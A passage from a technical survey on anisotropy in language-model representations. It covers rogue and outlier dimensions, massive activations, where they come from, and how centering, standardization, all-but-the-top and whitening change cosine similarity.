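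The results could differ because Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinate in all layers at once, while Timkey and van Schijndel disabled it in one late layer, where few or no further layers depend on it. The two groups also selected coordinates by different criteria. Together, the results suggest that a rogue dimension can matter a lot to the whole network, but that its share of the cosine similarity in one layer does not predict how much that layer's output depends on it.

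### Agreement with human ratings

If rogue dimensions hide information about meaning, correcting for them should bring cosines closer to human judgments. Timkey and van Schijndel used 4,577 word pairs from four sets of human ratings, including SimLex-999. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and computed the rank correlation between the cosines and the ratings. Then they compared the original vectors with four alternatives:

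| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| Standardization (subtract each coordinate's mean, divide by its standard deviation) | Consistent improvement in every model except in BERT's early layers |
| Mean subtraction alone | Substantial gains in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| All-but-the-top (subtract the mean, delete the seven directions of highest variance) | Generally effective, but poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
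| Replacing each value by its rank within the vector | Gains in all layers, though often smaller than from the other methods |

Mean subtraction failed because the rogue dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet have an exceptionally high variance as well as a large mean, and centering does not change variance. Centering lowered the mean cosine, so the vectors looked isotropic by that measure, but one to three coordinates still determined which pairs were similar.

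The results of all-but-the-top depended heavily on how many directions were deleted. In RoBERTa's last layer, deleting one direction worked better than deleting seven, which suggests that some of the other six carried useful information. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of deletions gave a significant improvement.

Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2020 that the last layers of these models show little or no correlation with human similarity judgments. A common explanation was that late layers specialize in predicting words. After standardization, however, the late layers matched the human ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. For the similarity of isolated words averaged over many contexts, which is all this evidence covers, the decline with depth therefore came from the measure.

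### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Rogue dimensions, outlier dimensions and massive activations are defined differently and affect similarity differently, but later papers often treat them as one phenomenon. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), for example, begins its history of massive activations with Timkey and van Schijndel's observations on GPT-2.

| Term | What it refers to | Criterion | Unchanged by rotation? |
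|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue dimension | One coordinate | Its mean or variance dominates cosine or distance | No |
| Outlier dimension | One coordinate | Its layer-normalization parameters are extreme in many layers | No |
| Massive activation | One value, at one token | It exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times the median or more | No |
| Dominant direction | Any direction in the space | The variance along it is very high | Yes |

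Kovaleva and colleagues identify outlier dimensions from the model's weights. They count a coordinate as an outlier if both its scale and its bias lie at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half the layers. They relaxed the number of layers for BERT-large and the number of standard deviations for RoBERTa. In BERT-base they found two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381, where up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values. They suspected that these coordinates cause the anisotropy that Ethayarajh had reported. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) uses a narrower definition, which also requires that disabling the coordinate reduce performance on a language-understanding task by at least five times the usual amount.

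In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) defined massive activations, which are individual values far larger than the median. In LLaMA2-7B, their main example, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence at one layer are massive activations. These appear only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Sun and colleagues also found 10 "outlier features", coordinates with large values at many tokens, in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these coordinates contained a massive activation.

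LLaMA2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, two of which have massive activations. At the first token, these two average about 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose the others have a standard deviation of 0.5, in line with the values that Sun and colleagues list. An ordinary token's vector then has length 32, and the first token's has length 2,968. Two first tokens from unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.9999, and a first token and an ordinary token have a cosine near 0. The cosine between two ordinary tokens does not change, because neither vector contains the extreme values.

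Image models show a similar pattern. In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) compared token vectors from different images within one layer of the SigLIP encoder. The mean cosine similarity was 0.89 for tokens with extreme values and 0.26 for normal tokens.

A massive activation can also create a dominant direction. In the example above, first tokens produce about 98% of the total variance in a sample of 128-token texts, although they make up only one token in 128. The dominant direction combines both special coordinates, with weights of 0.86 and −0.51, so it doesn't align with either one. The first principal component of this sample would explain nearly all the variance, but it would only separate first tokens from the rest.

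Depth also helps distinguish massive activations from rogue dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks in Llama and Qwen models add massive activations to the hidden state and a few late blocks cancel them, so the activations mainly affect the middle layers. XLNet's rogue dimension, by contrast, was strongest in the last three layers.

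### Why three of the four depend on the coordinate system

Rotating a cloud of vectors about the origin changes their coordinates but not their lengths, dot products, cosines or the distances between them. The principal components rotate with the cloud, and the variances along them stay the same.

Suppose the vectors of XLNet's last layer are rotated so that the axis of coordinate 667 runs diagonally through all 768 coordinates. The value of 180 becomes 180/√768 = 6.5 in every coordinate, and each coordinate then supplies about 0.13% of the part of the mean cosine that used to come from coordinate 667 alone. No coordinate is rogue any longer, but the cosines are unchanged and therefore just as misleading. A rotation can also remove a massive activation. The first token of LLaMA2-7B, with a length of 2,968, would have a value of about 46 in each of 4,096 coordinates, which is below the threshold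 of 100.

Outlier dimensions depend on the coordinates for a different reason. Layer normalization has one scale and one bias per coordinate. In the rotated system, the learned scale would become a matrix that mixes coordinates, so there would be no single weight to call extreme.

This qualifies one of Timkey and van Schijndel's conclusions. They argued that anisotropy is not a global property of the space because a few coordinates produce it. That is true in the coordinates the model uses. Regardless of the choice of coordinates, the vectors share a large common mean and vary strongly along a few directions, which in these models lie close to single coordinate axes.

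The model's own coordinates are still worth inspecting, because layer normalization acts on them separately and because a problem confined to one coordinate is easy to find and remove. But deleting or rescaling coordinates works only while the problem stays aligned with them. The positions of outlier dimensions have no meaning across models. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that they differ between two released versions of the same BERT-base configuration.

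*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant, which rotate a model's internal vectors to spread out extreme values before storing them with few bits. Someone who searched such a model for rogue dimensions could find none and wrongly conclude that its cosine similarities were reliable.

### How large the values are in current models

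Newer models still have extreme activation values, but the size of these values varies enormously between models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured activations at nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences. The largest values reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in Llama-3-8B they rose gradually to only 30 to 40 in the last layers. In the middle layers of models with very large values, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance, whereas it took hundreds in models where the values rose gradually.

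Sun and colleagues found massive activations, which by definition exceed 100, in Llama-3-8B too. The contrast probably arises because Li and Subramani measured only certain words. Llama's tokenizer puts a start marker before the text by default, so a word is never the first token. Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia have no such default, so a word that opens a sentence is the first token and can have the extreme value. These are the three model families in which Li and Subramani saw the spectrum collapse.

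Chen and colleagues' measurements of Qwen2.5-1.5B also suggest that the largest activations occur in only a few tokens. The token with the highest value, 7,968, has a median magnitude of 13.9, while only 1% of all activations exceed 3.72. If both figures describe the same layer, tokens of this kind make up at most about 2% of the total. However, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that the largest activations in Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia occur in every token's vector. The disagreement matters for measurement because leaving out the first token solves the problem if only a few tokens are affected, but not if a coordinate is large in every token.

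Chen and colleagues ran 24 versions of recent open models on the same 5,000 texts. Some of their results follow, with the ratio of the largest value in a token's vector to the median of that vector.

| Model | Largest value | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 184 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 2,616 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 |
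| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,849 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 |

Within a family, larger models usually had larger peaks, but across families, model size predicted peak size poorly. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B are close in size, but their peaks differed by a factor of 23. The smaller peak was in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The peaks in a similar pair from Qwen3.5 differed by a factor of 14, but two pairs are not enough to establish that the architecture is the cause.

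Cosine similarity depends on how large a coordinate is relative to the others, not on its absolute size. In a vector with 4,096 roughly normally distributed coordinates, a single coordinate makes up half of the squared length once it reaches about 95 times the median magnitude. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B do not meet the criterion for massive activations as Chen and colleagues apply it, because their ratios are below 1,000. Yet in both models, one coordinate can still dominate the vector of the token where it occurs. The threshold of 1,000 is useful for describing a striking phenomenon, but it is far too high for checking whether cosine similarity is safe to use.

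The absolute size of activations matters when researchers save hidden states in a compact number format. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32-bit precision because their activations exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that the common 16-bit format can hold (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025). Larger values become infinity, and a cosine computed from a vector containing infinity is undefined.

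## Where dominant directions come from and whether they carry information

Deleting a dominant component from saved hidden states is safe only if the component is irrelevant to the question being studied. Neither the component's origin nor the model's dependence on it is enough to establish whether it is relevant. Some researchers defend deletion on the grounds that the component is a by-product of, for example, rare words or the optimizer, but a by-product of training can still carry information. Others object that the model breaks without the component, but a model can depend on a component that is the same for every input.

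### Rare words and the optimizer

An early explanation starts from rare words. Training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. For a hidden state h, one step of plain gradient descent changes the unembedding vector of token i by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h$$

Here η is the step size, $p_i$ is the token's predicted probability, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes its vector slightly away from h. If the hidden states have a common mean, these pushes add up and the rare tokens' vectors all drift in the same direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) traces this account to Gao and colleagues (2019). Biś and colleagues (2021) described the result as a global drift and found that subtracting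 the mean made the vectors almost isotropic.

The formula also shows that rare words cannot be the whole cause. The values of y and the values of p each sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so the changes to the unembedding vectors sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore does not change their mean, unless weight decay shrinks it or the model also uses these vectors as input embeddings.

The Adam optimizer, a standard choice for language models, breaks this balance because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Suppose a vocabulary has three words with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Gradient descent moves the vectors by 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 times h, which sum to zero. Adam's first step moves all three by the same amount, one toward h and two away, so the mean shifts. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 49,999 vectors would move away. *Disentangling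 Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) identified these running estimates as a major contributor to embedding anisotropy. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's alternative, Coupled Adam, restores the balance by using one shared estimate for the whole vocabulary.

Adam may also explain why dominant directions often lie along single coordinates. A transformer's coordinates should be interchangeable, since rotating the hidden states and adjusting the weights to match gives essentially the same model. In a 2023 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers ruled out layer normalization and rounding error as causes of the alignment. They provisionally attributed it to Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately. Caples and Neuhaus followed up and also named Adam as the cause.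 This would explain the orientation of a dominant direction but not what it encodes.

Layer-normalization parameters can enlarge a coordinate in a trained model without being the original cause of outlier dimensions. Ruling out layer normalization as that cause is therefore consistent with Kovaleva and colleagues' use of extreme layer-normalization parameters to identify outlier dimensions. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that boost outlier coordinates in the last layer. In Pythia-12B, 16 of the 52 extreme scale parameters in the final normalization belonged to one of the 36 outlier coordinates, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The last feed-forward matrix boosted the same coordinates. In Llama-3-8B, the boost seemed to come from that matrix alone.

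*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* found that outliers tend to be larger for frequent input tokens, although the correlation weakens in later layers. Luo and colleagues (2021) linked the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to position, and when they trained RoBERTa without positional embeddings, the outliers disappeared. Outliers that follow frequency or position carry information about the input, even if that information has little to do with meaning.

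### The dispute over self-attention

If rare tokens were the only cause, models that read characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. Godey and colleagues measured the mean cosine similarity in four such architectures and found a significant value in at least one layer of each. In the speech models they tested, the mean cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested, which have no attention, were close to isotropic.

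Godey and colleagues then studied a BERT block with random weights. They added the same vector to all its inputs, and the outputs were always slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were. As the added vector grew, attention concentrated on fewer tokens. They also tracked queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine how much each token attends to the others, across checkpoints of a retrained BERT. The average query and the average key drifted in similar or opposite directions while attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues concluded that anisotropy arises when training favors sharp attention.

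A component shared by all queries can sharpen attention, but one shared by all keys cannot. A component shared by all keys adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so the softmax cancels it. A component m shared by all queries adds m·k to the score of a token with key k. This amount differs between tokens but doesn't depend on the query, so it directs every query toward the same tokens.

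*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) identified the large Pythia models as transformers with isotropic embedding spaces and found that training had optimized the models' final layer normalization for isotropy. This refutes the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic, but not the claim that attention tends to produce anisotropy. Godey and colleagues had also found exceptions, since the image transformers ViT and MiT had low mean cosines.

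However, the Pythia models are not isotropic throughout. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared about 500,000 hidden states per model from transformers and from Mamba models, which have no attention. A single principal component dominated the variance in the transformers, including Pythia-1.4B, while variance in Mamba was spread much more evenly. In Jamba2, which contains both kinds of layer, the top component's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and declined over the Mamba layers that followed. This is the best evidence that attention concentrates variance, because the comparison is within one network. The finding is compatible with Machina and Mercer's result if the final normalization evens out the variance across the attention layers' output.

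The evidence on attention is weaker for the common mean. Mamba-130M's nearly identical internal states show that an extreme common mean can arise without attention. Godey and colleagues tested whether the mean explains anisotropy by correlating its length with the mean cosine across layers. They found no significant correlation in some models, including most of the convolutional ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), interpreted the image results the opposite way, as showing the correlation in convolutional networks but not in transformers. The test cannot settle the question under either interpretation, because the mean cosine depends on the length of the mean relative to the total variance. If the length and the variance both grow with depth, the correlation can vanish even when the mean produces the entire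 mean cosine.

### An argument from syntax

Bernas and colleagues argued in 2026 that the structure of language, particularly syntax, favors a low-dimensional organization. They assumed that the vectors around any token lie near a smooth, curved surface with few dimensions. A short step of length t along this surface departs from the tangent plane by a distance on the order of t², or about 0.01 when t = 0.1. The gradient of a weight is proportional to its input, so training strengthens directions in the plane much faster than the others, and later training steps rely on them even more. The effect should be strongest for frequent words, whose embeddings stay closest to their average position during training. The correlation between log frequency and distance from that position was about −0.5 in Pythia and SmolLM2, but much weaker in the EuroBERT models.

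To test the theory, Bernas and colleagues extracted the directions of highest variance from early activations of ten models and compared the gradients along them with those along an equal number of orthogonal directions. Early in training, the gradients often had at least ten times as much energy per dimension in the high-variance directions. But a layer's gradient is a sum of terms that each contain the layer's input, so it will tend to be large along the directions where the input varies most. The experiment is consistent with a feedback loop between variance and learning, but it does not show that syntax supplies the directions, because any low-dimensional structure in the data could also supply them.

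### What models use them for

Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values. In Pythia-12B, the outliers shift predictions toward common words. When the researchers set all coordinates except the 36 outliers to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages. When they set only the outliers to zero, the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116.

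The outliers raise the scores of frequent words almost regardless of context. Where Pythia-12B predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to a token that gets nothing from them. The outliers thus work like a fixed prior for frequent words, which the remaining coordinates outweigh when another word fits better. Macocco and colleagues found this pattern in five of the eight models.

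In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues traced massive activations mainly to early feed-forward blocks that strongly amplify one direction s of their input h. The output in an affected coordinate is approximately λ(s·h)², where λ is a large constant. All the affected coordinates respond to nearly the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed ratios. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes a simplifying assumption in this account, finding that a single coordinate of the block's input switches the spike on in models from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

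In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, the first token's vector has length 2,968, and normalization rescales it to length √4,096 = 64 before each block. The two massive activations become 55 and −32, and the standard deviation of the other coordinates shrinks to about 0.01. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the text, which is why Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters.

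Attention heads can use the token carrying this constant vector as a sink, giving it much of their attention regardless of its meaning. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts that models with explicit learnable attention biases do not develop massive activations. The constant may not be ideal for the model, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports better performance after partly relaxing the first token's rigid representation.

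The common mean can also act as a bias. A feed-forward unit computes w·x + b from its input x and is mostly inactive when the result is negative. If every input contains the same vector m, then w·m is added to every result, just as b is. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured w·m and b in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the middle layers, w·m was about 50 times b and kept most units inactive most of the time.

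Tuomi then removed the part of each hidden state that lies along the mean direction at layer 10. The share of strongly active units rose about ninefold, and the model's predictions shifted by a KL divergence of 0.52. Removing the same amount along a random direction shifted them by 0.02. When Tuomi moved the removed part onto the mean direction of layer 18, which is almost parallel to that of layer 10, the shift was only 0.004. Two other models responded similarly, but the mechanism was absent in OPT.

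So Phi-2 depends on its common mean, but the mean carries almost no information about which prose passage is in the input. Estimates of the mean from two halves of the same corpus had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 with each other. The mean does vary with the kind of text. The prose mean had a cosine of 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean for computer code, and close to zero with the mean for a single repeated token.

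### Why some removals do damage and others do not

Disabling one coordinate throughout RoBERTa more than doubled its loss, while zeroing the coordinate that dominates cosine similarity barely affected the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Macocco and colleagues' results for the last layer cover nearly the whole range between these two effects. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting the next token before and after the researchers set its outliers to zero.

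| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates (a few dozen) never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so the damage depends on which coordinates are removed.

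An enormous coordinate can be harmless because of how the last layer produces scores. A coordinate with value c adds c times the matching entry of a token's unembedding vector to that token's score. Adding the same amount to every token's score does not change the softmax output, so the coordinate affects predictions only to the extent that these entries differ between tokens. Several outliers can also cancel one another. In OPT-13B, their combined contribution to the score of the token they most favor was almost zero. Cosine similarity between hidden states does not involve the unembedding vectors, so it reflects neither effect.

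The effect of removing a dominant direction also depends on the layer. In Phi-2, removing the mean direction produced a KL divergence of 1.43 at layer 6, 0.52 at layer 10 and 0.27 at layer 14, which fits the contrast between the RoBERTa result and the late-layer results.

The replacement value probably matters too, because later layers may never have received zeros in these coordinates during training. When Tuomi replaced the massive-activation coordinates at layer 16 of Phi-2 with their averages over the corpus, the model's top prediction stayed the same at 87% of positions. Removing the mean direction at the same layer left it unchanged at 70%. These interventions affect different components, so they don't cleanly compare zeros with averages, but they suggest that a model can depend on a coordinate having roughly its usual value while making little use of its variation.

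These experiments don't show that a good language model must have such components. When Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalization, language modeling did not get worse. A model comes to rely on the components it is trained with, but training without them may lead to another solution.

### Does anisotropy make models worse?

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, changed the variance directly. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks with an extra loss term that raised or lowered isotropy, as measured by IsoScore*. Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose. With the term set to lower isotropy, the models beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons, but usually by less than one point. Ordinary fine-tuning also had fewer settings to tune, so the trend across levels of isotropy is better evidence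 than these gains. Rudman and Eickhoff caution that fine-tuning may not show how a model would perform if it were trained to be isotropic from the start.

They also tested an older method that penalizes high mean cosine similarity. It mainly shifted the mean, largely in one coordinate, and left IsoScore* below 0.01 in all three models on a sentiment task. Earlier studies that attributed improvements from this method or from centering to isotropy had therefore changed the common mean rather than evened out the variance.

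Unequal variance could help partly because it allows representations to form clusters. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argued that isotropy is incompatible with clusters and works against the objectives of linear classifiers. Suppose two equally large clusters have centers at +3 and −3 on one axis and a variance of 1 in every direction. Their combined variance is 10 along that axis and 1 elsewhere. Equalizing the combined variance across directions would bring the centers within two standard deviations of each other, so the clusters would be wide compared with the gap between them. Deleting the direction of highest variance would be worse, because it would remove the only difference between the clusters.

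However, the conflict is mild for a single pair of clusters. In 768 dimensions, the example has an IsoScore of 0.91, while Rudman and colleagues found values below 0.18 in real models. Clusters of this kind therefore cannot explain most of the anisotropy in those models. That anisotropy may still do little harm to clustering. Kulkarni and colleagues cite Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) for the finding that anisotropy is not detrimental to it.

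Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, measured dispersion as the average of one minus the cosine between final-layer vectors. They grouped 100,000 passages by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. In several model families, passages with lower perplexity had more widely dispersed vectors. Adding a loss term that pushed vectors apart during training also improved perplexity. This does not contradict Rudman and Eickhoff's main result, although it seems to, because one minus the mean cosine reflects the common mean and IsoScore* reflects the spectrum. A model could benefit from both a smaller common mean and more unequal variance.

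Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models with different sizes, amounts of data and training settings to test whether geometry predicts quality across models. For each model, they computed the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, a measure of how many directions the matrix uses. Better models often had a higher rank, but some models with almost the same loss differed in rank by a factor of two or more. Larger batches consistently raised the rank but did not always improve performance, and weaker weight decay lowered the rank.

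They also revisited a known problem in small Pythia models, whose loss worsens late in training as their rank collapses. A closely matched model from their series had neither problem, and a version with a much lower rank still did not get worse, so low rank alone was not enough to cause the decline. Mean cosine and other measures did not reliably predict performance either. The largest model had only 75 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current systems. It does show that a geometric score can reflect batch size or weight decay rather than how well a model has learned.

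### When "dominant, therefore noise" is valid

A component that is the same for every item in a sample cannot help to distinguish those items. The common mean is such a component, so subtracting it is justified when the aim is to compare items within one sample, even if the model would fail without it. If the sample mixes prose with code and the difference between them is part of the question, subtracting a separate mean from each group is not justified, because it would remove that difference.

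If the component does vary, the argument must also assume that the variation is unrelated to the property under study. The presence of a massive activation depends mainly on position and on tokens such as full stops, so it is noise in a study of word meaning, but it would be signal in a study of how models mark the start of a text. Frequency is harder to classify. It is a nuisance in a study of whether "buy" and "purchase" mean the same thing, but useful in a study of why a model produces one rather than the other.

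High variance alone does not show whether a direction carries information relevant to a researcher's question. The direction might separate first tokens from the rest or separate the classes the researcher wants to find. Knowing that Adam aligned it with a coordinate does not show which, since Adam could align either kind. Even if ablating the direction does not hurt the model's performance, the direction may still carry relevant information that later layers ignore or recover from other directions.

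A more direct test is to measure how well the deleted part predicts the property on its own, and how well the remainder does. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did this for facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, training probes on the top principal components alone and on everything else. Accuracy changed at similar rates in transformers and in Mamba models, despite the transformers' dominant first component. The transformers therefore did not store these facts mainly in the dominant direction. That supports deleting it in a study of such facts, but a study of syntax or sentiment would need its own test.

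## Centering, standardization, whitening and other corrections

Each of the common corrections subtracts something from the saved vectors, deletes part of them or rescales them. The corrections differ in what they treat as irrelevant, so they can give very different similarity scores for the same two words. Eight three-dimensional vectors are enough to show this.

### A small cloud with a rogue coordinate

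Adding a third coordinate to each of the four pairs (13, 7), (7, 1), (11, 3) and (9, 5) from the earlier covariance example, once with the value 60 and once with 100, gives eight vectors with mean (10, 4, 80). The first two coordinates each have variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The third coordinate is rogue, with a mean of 80 and a variance of 400, and is uncorrelated with the other two.

The items to compare, (13, 7, 100) and (7, 1, 100), lie on opposite sides of the mean in the first two coordinates. The offsets are (13, 7, 100) − (9, 5, 60) = (4, 2, 40) and (9, 5, 100) − (7, 1, 60) = (2, 4, 40).

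| Correction | Items | Offsets | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 0.998 | | |
| Centering | 0.914 | 0.998 | Common mean | Variances and correlations |
| Zeroing coordinate 3 | 0.939 | 0.800 | One coordinate | Everything in the others, including their mean |
| Standardization | −0.565 | 0.900 | Mean, unequal variance of coordinates | Correlations |
| All-but-the-top, one direction | −1.000 | 0.800 | Mean, direction of highest variance | Unequal variance in the rest |
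| PCA or ZCA whitening | −0.333 | 0.500 | Mean, unequal variance, correlations | Clusters and other structure beyond the covariance |
| Rank correlation | 1.000 | 0.500 | Sizes of the values in a vector | Their order |

None of these rows is the true similarity, because we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the third coordinate matters. Standardization and whitening keep it but give it the same variance as the others. Its share of the total variance is then still a third here, but would be 1/768 in a model with 768 coordinates.

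### Centering and zeroing a coordinate

Centering takes the mean μ of a sample and subtracts it from every vector:

$$x' = x - \mu$$

The two items become (3, 3, 20) and (−3, −3, 20). Their cosine stays at 0.914 because the third coordinate is 20 above its mean in both items, which outweighs their difference in the other two coordinates.

Centering by subtracting the same mean from every vector does not change the offset between any two of them, because the mean cancels. Distances and the covariance matrix also stay the same. But centering countries and capitals separately would change every country-to-capital offset by the difference between the two means.

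Centering has to come before rescaling to length 1, because rescaling first would change the mean. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) centered and then rescaled unembedding vectors to find which tokens are most strongly associated with each attention head.

To zero out rogue coordinates, a researcher ranks the coordinates by their share of the mean cosine or by their variance, then sets the highest-ranked ones to zero in every vector. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) found that coordinate 588 of the multilingual model XLM-R contributed 0.77 of a mean cosine of 0.92 in layer 8. Removing it made the best match for a sentence stand out much more clearly among candidate translations. Which coordinates are removed depends on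 the cutoff. For example, in the output layer of a related model tuned for sentence similarity, several coordinates exceeded three standard deviations but none exceeded five.

Zeroing rogue dimensions does not remove the mean of the remaining coordinates. In the small cloud, (13, 7) and (7, 1) still have a cosine of 0.939. Centering the remaining coordinates as well changes the cosine to −1.

### Standardization

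Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$x'_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The standard deviations are √5, √5 and 20, so the offsets become (1.79, 0.89, 2) and (0.89, 1.79, 2). The third coordinate no longer dominates the others. The first two still have a correlation of 0.8, so the cloud has nine times as much variance along (1, 1) as along (1, −1).

The result of standardization depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees does not change the raw cosines, but the variances along the new axes are 9 and 1. Standardizing the rotated cloud gives −0.333 for the items and 0.500 for the offsets, compared with −0.565 and 0.900 before. Standardization also barely reduces a dominant direction spread evenly over all the coordinates.

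### All-but-the-top

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined word2vec, GloVe and other static embeddings. In each, the common mean was between a sixth and a half as long as the average vector. After they subtracted it, a few directions still held much of the variance. They proposed to remove both:

1. Subtract the mean μ from every vector.
2. Compute the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on, in order of variance.
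3. Subtract the part of each centered vector that lies along the first D components.

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(u_i \cdot (x-\mu)\big)\,u_i$$

As a rule of thumb, "All-but-the-Top" sets D, the number of top principal components to remove, to about d/100, where d is the number of dimensions. For 300-dimensional vectors, it removes three components from word2vec and two from GloVe. This reverses the usual practice of discarding the weakest directions as noise. The paper justifies the removal mainly by better results on word and sentence tasks. It also reports that a word's position along the top two components reflects its frequency to a considerable degree.

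The last step of the algorithm as printed uses the projection of the original vector, uᵢ · x, rather than of the centered one, which adds part of the common mean back with its sign reversed. In the small cloud, the third coordinate would become −80 in all eight vectors and the items would have a cosine of 0.994. The formula above avoids this.

On SimLex-999, the correction raised GloVe's rank correlation with human ratings from 40.8 to 45.0 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) and word2vec's from 44.2 to 45.1. On one older set of word pairs, GloVe's correlation fell from 77.0 to 74.4. For text classification, Mu and Viswanath tried values of D from 0 to 4 and reported the best result, which favors the corrected vectors because the uncorrected ones were tested in only one version.

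Accuracy on analogy questions rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. They suggested that subtracting one word vector from another already cancels the mean and some dominant components. That is true of the offset, but the usual method is to find the word closest to Paris − France + China, and this sum still contains one copy of the mean.

### Whitening

Standardization equalizes the variance of the coordinates, and whitening equalizes it in every direction. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, set out the general theory. A matrix W whitens a cloud with covariance Σ if the vectors W(x − μ) have variance 1 in every coordinate and no correlations. This requires

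$$W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition. To construct the two most common ones, write Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances. PCA whitening rotates the centered vectors onto the components and divides by the standard deviation along each. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates back:

$$W_{\text{PCA}} = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top \qquad W_{\text{ZCA}} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$$

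For two centered items or two offsets u and v, the dot product after whitening is (Wu)·(Wv) = uᵀWᵀWv = uᵀΣ⁻¹v. The cosine becomes

$$\cos_w(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}}$$

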